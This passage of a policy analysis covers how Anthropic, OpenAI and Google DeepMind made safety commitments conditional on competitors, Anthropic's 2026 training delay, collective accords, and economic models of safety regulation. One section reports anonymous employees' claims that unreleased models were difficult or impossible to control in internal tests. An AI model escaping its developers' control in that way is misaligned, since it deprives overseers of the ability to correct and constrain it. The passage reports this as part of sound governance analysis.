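Amodei's phrase "certain kinds of safety conversations" fits the top two rows, but the slowdown he proposed belongs in the third, where guidance would give the companies little protection. If Congress exempted such agreements, it could require developers to spend the money they saved by slowing down on safety research. In the example, each company would then lose $0.5 billion by slowing down instead of gaining $0.5 billion, and only companies that cared about the accidents would still want to sign.

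## How companies have changed their safety commitments

A developer that makes a safety promise by itself avoids the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown but bears the whole burden. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each responded by making part of their safety policies depend on what competitors do. They mostly give competition as the reason, though Anthropic also mentions politics.

### Promises that depend on competitors

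Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025, the company still called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, treat this as a commitment to pause. From October 2024, however, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. But the main promise read as unconditional, and many people took it that way.

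Anthropic withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stronger ones that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix lists the situations in which the company still makes commitments based on where its competitors stand.

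| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
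| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row probably describes the current market best, so the withdrawn promise would have mattered most there. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while careless developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

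Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its public case. It also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that some of the safeguards it had in mind may be beyond any one company. The research organization RAND had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments but gave it credit for saying so openly before it had to break one.

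The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk with safeguards in place. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it added that if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI reasoned that an unsafe release by another company raises the risk for everybody and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

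Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately attacked the clause and a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new version wasn't much of a commitment anyway, because it was vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition about what other companies do. The first version, from May 2024, described capability levels at which a model would need more protection. The second, from February 2025, presented the protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Google argued, much as Anthropic later did, that one company's precautions do little for society if others don't take them. But the framework got stricter in other ways. In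 September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, five months after OpenAI had relaxed its own rules on a similar risk.

### What a conditional promise is worth

OpenAI's clause could lower safeguards across an industry almost to the level of the weakest developer's, but no further, because a developer using it must stay more protective than the competitor that prompted the change. Suppose three developers' filters stop 95, 90 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. If the first two had OpenAI's clause and used it fully, they could drop to just above 60 percent. The condition about overall risk might keep them well above that.

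Anthropic's conditions, by contrast, oblige it to do more when competitors do. Such a promise should be easier to keep than an unconditional one. In the earlier example of two developers that both value safety, pausing together was worth $2.5 billion to each, and pausing alone cost a developer $2 billion. If the only alternative is that neither pauses, a developer gains on average by pausing when it thinks the other is more than about 44 percent likely to pause too.

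Anthropic asks for much more certainty than that, requiring "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, any one of which could spoil the pause, and their decisions were independent, even the 44 percent standard would require being about 85 percent sure of each. The company admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a condition applies. Outside audits are therefore more important than they look. These promises would take effect if an auditor could confirm what each developer was doing, but without one, a developer can nearly always say it wasn't sure.

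### The dates and the politics

Several of the changes came close to political or commercial events.

| Date | Change | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February 4, 2025 | Google makes its safeguards partly conditional, and drops a pledge not to develop AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance | Two weeks earlier, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order and DeepSeek released its R1 model |
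| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about competitors | The press reports that OpenAI has shortened its safety reviews |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to drop its limits on military use |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model | Democrats have just won Congress, and Anthropic has just listed its shares |

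None of these pairs of events proves that one caused the other. The February 24 pair looks the most suspicious, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which is part of the new policy, includes an archived goal dated February 19. The person who led the rewrite had also been pushing for it for about a year. The Pentagon was asking for something else, and two days after February 24 Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use. A company giving in to the Pentagon would presumably have dropped those first.

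By Anthropic's own account, politics did affect the rewrite in a broader way. The company had hoped its thresholds would eventually prompt governments to act, but by 2026 it had concluded that Washington was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Anthropic was disappointed that laws hadn't passed, which is different from giving in to a threat. Google gave a more directly political explanation for dropping its weapons pledge. It cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security.

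Some changes probably had more to do with convenience. Anthropic's policy originally required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and lengthened the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it first put one of its security standards into effect, it narrowed the list of insiders the standard had to protect against. It said the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks in question. Both explanations may be right, but a company that writes its own rules can usually find a good reason to change one that has become inconvenient.

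### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic made its biggest voluntary pause so far after it had dropped its promise to pause. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the delay as part of a wider effort to slow the field down. He said that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend.

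The delay would cost Anthropic revenue if it pushes back the release date. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, a frontier version loses roughly a quarter of its revenue share in six weeks, and Anthropic's current models would have to compete with rivals' newer models for longer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models as well.

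Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who now have employee-like access at Anthropic could settle the question if they were free to publish what the company's chips were doing in December.

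Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, adding nearly $70 billion to the value of a company worth close to $1 trillion. Investors may have thought that caution protects the business, or that the company was far enough ahead that caution wouldn't hurt it. But Nolan also describes rumors that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, so some may have bought shares for that reason.

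The delay also followed a November 10 filing in which Anthropic formally warned investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones. The same threshold is meant to define the "highly capable" models in the appendix on competitors, so those clauses may soon face their first real test. If Anthropic decides that no competitor is close behind, it has promised to delay until it can show that the risk is contained. It has promised much less if it decides that one is, which gives it an incentive to rate its competitors' progress highly.

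Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference is a fair measure of how much longer the company is willing to wait if its competitors must wait too.

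### Doubts among employees

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, who said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell how common these views are.

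One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would prevent misuse by customers, but many safety promises apply mainly to models that customers can use. For example, the public framework OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements covers models it has released, but covers those it uses internally only in some cases. In response to the report, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

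### Whether one company's example pulls others up

Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier makes its competitors more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Recruiting is his main example. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

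Amodei's claim is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can choose among a handful of employers. But he names no practice that spread this way, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. His more serious objection is that a company that has to stay near the front to set an example also pushes others to go faster. He also considers the standard Anthropic sets woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

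OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months later, though no law required either company to do so. Anthropic says that some other companies have adopted filters similar to its own that block questions about biological weapons.

Even so, the companies may have been responding to the same outside influences. OpenAI credits the idea of such policies to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rather than to Anthropic. In 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks if they didn't already have them. Anthropic may have been the first to act on an idea that was already spreading.

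Regulation explains more of the similarity from 2025 on. OpenAI (2026) said the purpose of the governance framework it published that May was to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code. But those rules drew on the voluntary frameworks, so the two explanations partly overlap, because an example set by one company became a duty for all of them. The best test would be a practice that no government has asked for and that competitors copied soon after one company adopted it. The biological weapons filters may qualify, if the dates confirm that competitors followed soon after the first company.

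One company's example can also lead others to weaken their commitments. Anthropic's 2024 footnote about lowering safeguards came before similar clauses at Google and OpenAI. Both competitors had already lowered public expectations of their own commitments by the time Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if others did not.

### Signing together

Developers have signed three collective commitments since 2025 that might keep any one of them from being attacked for its promises.

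| Commitment | Who signed | Who did not | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta | A safety framework, risk assessments, outside evaluation in many cases, security measures and incident reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Companies outside the six | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
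| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and six countries, including France and Canada | Google, Meta, the United States and China | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The EU code is the strongest of these because it has a law behind it. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe, and following the code is one way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. xAI declined to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, calling parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and persuade regulators in some other way that it does, which limits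 what it gained by refusing.

The Paris Call asks for much less. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google didn't sign it, but that doesn't mean much by itself, because Google signed the other two accords. Meta signed only the accord that its own government organized. The White House is considering whether to make that accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

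A company that tests its models or reports incidents is now harder to single out, because its main competitors have promised to do much the same. But none of these commitments covers the two limits for which the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and neither the accord nor the Paris Call addresses what work a developer may refuse. Anthropic's competitors would have had to insist on the same two limits to protect them.

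## What the cases share and the market structure they point to

In the AI cases, the companies that pushed for a costly measure have so far gained little from it. The clearest gain went to OpenAI when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have asked for that exclusion.

| Case | Who acted | Cost raised | Competitor's gain | Role of the safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
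| State safety laws | Legislators, with Anthropic's support | Mostly fixed costs for the largest developers, including Anthropic | None visible | Voluntary policies became the model for the law |
| Election spending | Investors and executives on both sides | Campaign money | None so far | Small, since the fight was over lobbying for laws |
| Pentagon exclusion | Defense officials | Lost customers and the threat of losing many more | OpenAI won a contract | The dispute began with it |
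| Chip export limits | Federal government, with Anthropic's support | Marginal cost and delay for Chinese developers | Probably some, for all leading American developers | Small |
| June 2026 order | Commerce Department, after a report from Amazon | 18 days of lost sales, then a less useful product | At most a few weeks' advantage | Anthropic's warnings and safeguards helped officials make their case |
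| Musk's lawsuit | The owner of a competitor | Legal fees and perhaps dearer capital | None found | The founding promises were the basis of the claim |
| Subscribers' lawsuit | Customers | Legal fees and the risk of triple damages | None visible | Calls for a joint slowdown were the basis of the claim |

Competitors or their investors were behind four of the seven cases: the state laws, the election spending, the chip limits and Musk's lawsuit. The chip limits fit the theory best because they raise costs only for rivals, though their effect is hard to measure.

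The size of the cost depended more on the legal instrument than on who wanted it. A legislature writes rules for a class of companies, so a developer that lobbies for a safety law is usually covered by it too. An official can send one company a letter that takes effect the same day. By the rough estimates above, California's law costs a large developer at most $10 million a year, while Anthropic thought the government's measures could cost it billions in 2026 alone.

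Publicizing precautions seems to have left developers more exposed than taking them did. A company that quietly took the same precautions would have given Commerce officials and the subscribers' lawyers much less to quote. It would still have quarreled with the Pentagon, which objected to the limits themselves. But a promise that nobody hears about can't reassure customers or pressure competitors, so secrecy would remove much of its value.

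Seven cases are a small sample, and Anthropic appears in six of them. The company also criticized the administration in public, its employees gave money to candidates, and it had the model that officials feared most. Any of these might have drawn the same response even without a safety commitment. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody reported, such as a change in contract terms.

### Anthropic's own account of the risk

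In October 2026, Anthropic published the registration statement that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company listed the Pentagon case, the possible return of export controls, the White House's review framework and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It also said its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom might attract antitrust scrutiny, which would have little to do with safety. *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*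 (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that the company had no plans to change its behavior.

Companies have a legal reason to disclose every risk they can think of, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed than over one it left out. So we learn very little from a sentence about what "could" happen. Sentences about what has already happened deserve more weight, because a company can get into trouble for inventing them. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes one from Anthropic, which wrote that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face.

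That is a disadvantage of openness, and it gives every developer a reason to publish less. Anthropic probably had the June order in mind, among other things. A law that makes all developers publish the same things would remove much of that disadvantage, which is another defensive reason for Anthropic to support one.

Lansing is more suspicious and thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of AI regulation, since it chose which California safety bill to back and has been quietly promoting its own federal bill in Congress. In the filing, Anthropic described its advocacy as a risk to investors that could raise its costs and slow its growth "relative to competitors". This is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect to profit from regulation, because its lawyers would surely have removed any sentence telling investors that it did.

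Anthropic gave no estimate of what political hostility had cost it. Nolan reports that the company warned the Pentagon dispute might do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its sales show little sign of this so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than three months earlier. That was slow growth by Anthropic's standards, but Mowshowitz doesn't list politics among the causes. He blames unpopular models, problems with data retention and stronger competition from OpenAI, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

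The filing may also understate what Anthropic would give up for safety. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and thinks Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for other companies. A company about to sell shares has very little reason to dwell on revenue it might sacrifice, though it has good reason to exaggerate its dangers.

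### What happens when a rule burdens one part of the market

Anthropic complains about rules that apply to one competitor and not another. Two formal models cover a related problem, in which a rule applies only to the company that develops an AI model or only to the businesses that adapt it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* has one developer and one specialist, such as a company that turns a general model into a medical assistant. They first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version:

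developer's profit = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety level the developer reaches, β₁ is the final level, δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. The table gives the results when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally.

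| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule that requires the specialist to reach at least 0.40 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40. Because the specialist must now meet the minimum whatever the developer does, the developer stops investing and leaves the whole job to the specialist. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. A lower one changes nothing, and a higher one can't reduce safety. The paper proves that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire.

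A rule on the developer alone raises safety, but it cuts the developer's profit by a third and raises the specialist's by two thirds. Rules on both firms can raise both profits. The firms wouldn't reach the required levels voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half the revenue. The law can hold them to an agreement that neither could enforce itself. Without it, if the developer reached 0.50 and trusted the specialist to do its part, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75.

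The paper suggests this may help explain why companies openly ask for regulation. A developer might simply want its business partners to do their share, which is a different motive from hurting rivals or defending a costly promise.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a more reassuring result about weak rules. It considers one developer and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that all use the developer's model to answer customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, but the developer isn't liable for them.

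1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect for training.
2. It bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The cost of accidents falls as the data grows, in proportion to 1/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the developer's data, k is the agency's, and β measures how quickly the model learns from data. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data helps an agency less than its own does. Each agency adds data until another unit costs more than it saves, so it aims for a fixed total and supplies whatever the developer hasn't.

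Suppose that total is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer collects 1,600 units, they count as 40, and each agency adds 60. A law that makes the developer collect 2,500 units, which count as 50, moves work from the agencies to the developer but leaves the total at 100. A law that requires 14,400 units from the developer raises the total to 120, and the agencies stop adding any. A law that makes the agencies reach 120 leaves the developer at 1,600, and each agency adds 80. Safety is the same under the last two laws, but the developer does the extra work under the first and the agencies do it under the second.

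In this model, a minimum standard never reduces safety, though a very strict one can drive the developer out of the market. Without regulation, agencies tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit, because part of each agency's gain comes from its competitors. The developer may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit in fees. Making the developer share existing liability doesn't change how much anyone invests, because the developer charges the agencies more in response.

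The two models give different results for weak rules, probably mainly because the companies bargain at different times. In the backfiring model, the companies split the revenue before the developer decides how much to invest, so neglecting safety doesn't reduce the developer's share. In the travel agency model, the developer invests first and then has to persuade the agencies to pay. Long contracts at fixed prices should therefore make backfiring more likely.

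California's and New York's laws put their main duties on developers, so they aren't the kind that backfires. A federal law would be closer to that kind if it canceled those duties without replacing them and left states free to impose weak rules on businesses that use AI. That is a reason to look at which state laws Congress overrides, as well as how many.

Neither model includes political attack. In both, regulators apply the rules evenly, no competitor lobbies them, and no official can punish a company for doing more than the law requires. The travel agency model also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of the frontier laws.

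We can add a crude version of an attack to the backfiring model. With no regulation, the developer earns about 0.19 if it invests in safety and 0.125 if it doesn't. Suppose officials punish developers that invest voluntarily. If the expected punishment is more than a third of the profit from investing, the developer does better to invest nothing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.25. A law that required the same investment of every developer would bring safety back to 0.50 if officials didn't also punish companies for obeying it.

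### Where the market stands

Developers report their AI revenue too differently for a reliable table of revenue shares, even though Anthropic's share sale has made its accounts public. The concentration index gives the best overall picture. The index and the other figures below, except Anthropic's revenue, come from research described earlier.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
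| Concentration index | 2,086, down from 4,558 three years earlier |
| Number of developers | Five or six that have traded the lead, with about ten more close behind |
| Prices for a given quality | Falling by about 70 percent a year |
| Open-weight models | About 90 percent cheaper than similar closed models, with under 30 percent of traffic |
| Lag of the best open-weight model | About three months overall, and six to seven in cybersecurity |

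The leading company can change within months. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, mainly because Anthropic had focused early on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI in the next quarter. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes customers switching back and forth between the two.

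Four market structures could develop from the present one. More than one could exist at once, since the government could buy on different terms from businesses.

### A few large firms protected by compliance costs

Critics of Anthropic's lobbying predict this outcome. It requires compliance costs high enough to make a competitor leave or stay out, a threshold low enough to cover companies of that size, and customers who can't easily switch to a foreign or open-weight model.

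So far, concentration has fallen, and compliance is a small part of the cost of competing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even at the high estimate of $60 million a year, ten years of complying with Anthropic's own federal proposal would cost less than 0.1 percent of that. If only three developers remain in 2030, chip prices will probably explain it better than audit costs. Financing from suppliers also matters, since a newcomer would struggle under any law without a backer like Amazon, whose credit facility for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

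An early sign of this structure would be developers that stop growing just below a legal threshold, for instance by training several models slightly smaller than the law covers. Another would be fewer new companies training frontier models after a threshold drops. Newcomers have still raised billions, but there is no good count of how many entered before and after the state laws.

Profit margins are also worth watching. The Morningstar analyst estimated Anthropic's margin at 44 percent and thought it had to reach 70 percent to justify the company's expected share price. If it rose that far soon after a strict law took effect, critics would have a much stronger case, though cheaper computing could also raise it. A brief rise in market concentration would prove little, since the rise that followed Europe's data protection law disappeared within months.

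### Separate government and commercial markets

A developer might sell the government a model with few restrictions and sell everyone else a more cautious one. Others might sell only to the government or only to other customers. This split could last if officials keep insisting on "any lawful use" and contractors can use one model for Pentagon work and another for the rest of their business.

The Pentagon exclusion has already moved the market some way in this direction. The narrower form now in force allows this shift, but the broader form that a California judge blocked would have prevented it by barring contractors from using Claude for anything.

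The government has bought too little to dictate commercial terms. The Pentagon agreement is worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Government sales may also be too small to support a separate product. Suppose a special version costs $50 million a year to train, secure and support. At a 44 percent margin, a developer would need about $114 million in government sales to cover that cost. A developer with lower sales would have to sell the government its commercial model on different contract terms, and the government would then worry about what the model refuses to do.

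The figures to watch are government sales as a share of each developer's revenue and the number of contractors that keep two suppliers. A more worrying sign would be a developer that removed a restriction for the military and then dropped it for all its other customers. Extra protections in commercial contracts, which Anthropic told investors it might have to offer, would show political risk spreading from the government market to the commercial one.

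### Convergence on the weakest commitments

Developers could also weaken their safety promises until none promises more than the least careful developer. That would happen if customers didn't pay extra for safety, officials punished unusual promises, and each company reserved the right to weaken its promises when competitors did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. The signs of this decline would be a company using such a provision to weaken its safeguards, and competitors doing the same within a few months.

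The lag of open-weight models affects how much a closed developer's safeguards can achieve. Suppose a developer puts a strict filter on a dangerous new ability. If anyone can download a model with the same ability and no filter three months later, the filter has bought three months. The six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity buys more time, which gives defenders longer to fix their software. As the lag shrinks, developers have less reason to pay for such safeguards, and a competitor has a better argument that they are pointless. (Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to whether two models are equally dangerous.)

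Open-weight models also change who does the safety work. In the travel agency model, having the option to use an open-weight model lowers the developer's fees but not its investment. If the agencies switch, each has to do nearly all the safety work itself. Total safety then falls wherever the developer had been supplying more than the agencies would have chosen.

Convergence is incomplete. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use at considerable cost, and later delayed a model on its own. But it had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's figures, and a poorer company might not have done the same. A better test will come when a developer with less money has to choose between keeping a promise and keeping a large customer.

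### Common rules for everyone

If every serious competitor has to take the same precautions, a company gains nothing by refusing. For this to hold, a rule has to cover the precaution, reach foreign and open-weight developers that compete for the same customers, and apply to everyone in the same way. The state laws and Europe's code partly meet these conditions, but the September accord among American developers isn't binding.

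Equal enforcement is the condition most often missing from the cases. A rule that covers every developer doesn't protect a company if an official can apply it to that company alone, and Anthropic told investors to expect something like that. Outsiders could check whether enforcement is equal by comparing how long each developer waits for a review, how many orders it receives, and whether similar test results lead to similar treatment, but the administration would first have to publish its review framework.

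Exempting open-weight models may affect price competition less than developers fear. If a closed model costs $10 and a similar open one costs $1, a rule that adds 5 percent to the closed model's price raises it to $10.50. Few customers already paying ten times as much will leave over another 50 cents. The delay caused by a review may be a more serious concern. If the open-weight share of traffic rises well above 30 percent soon after reviews become compulsory, while the price gap stays the same, the delay would be a likely cause.
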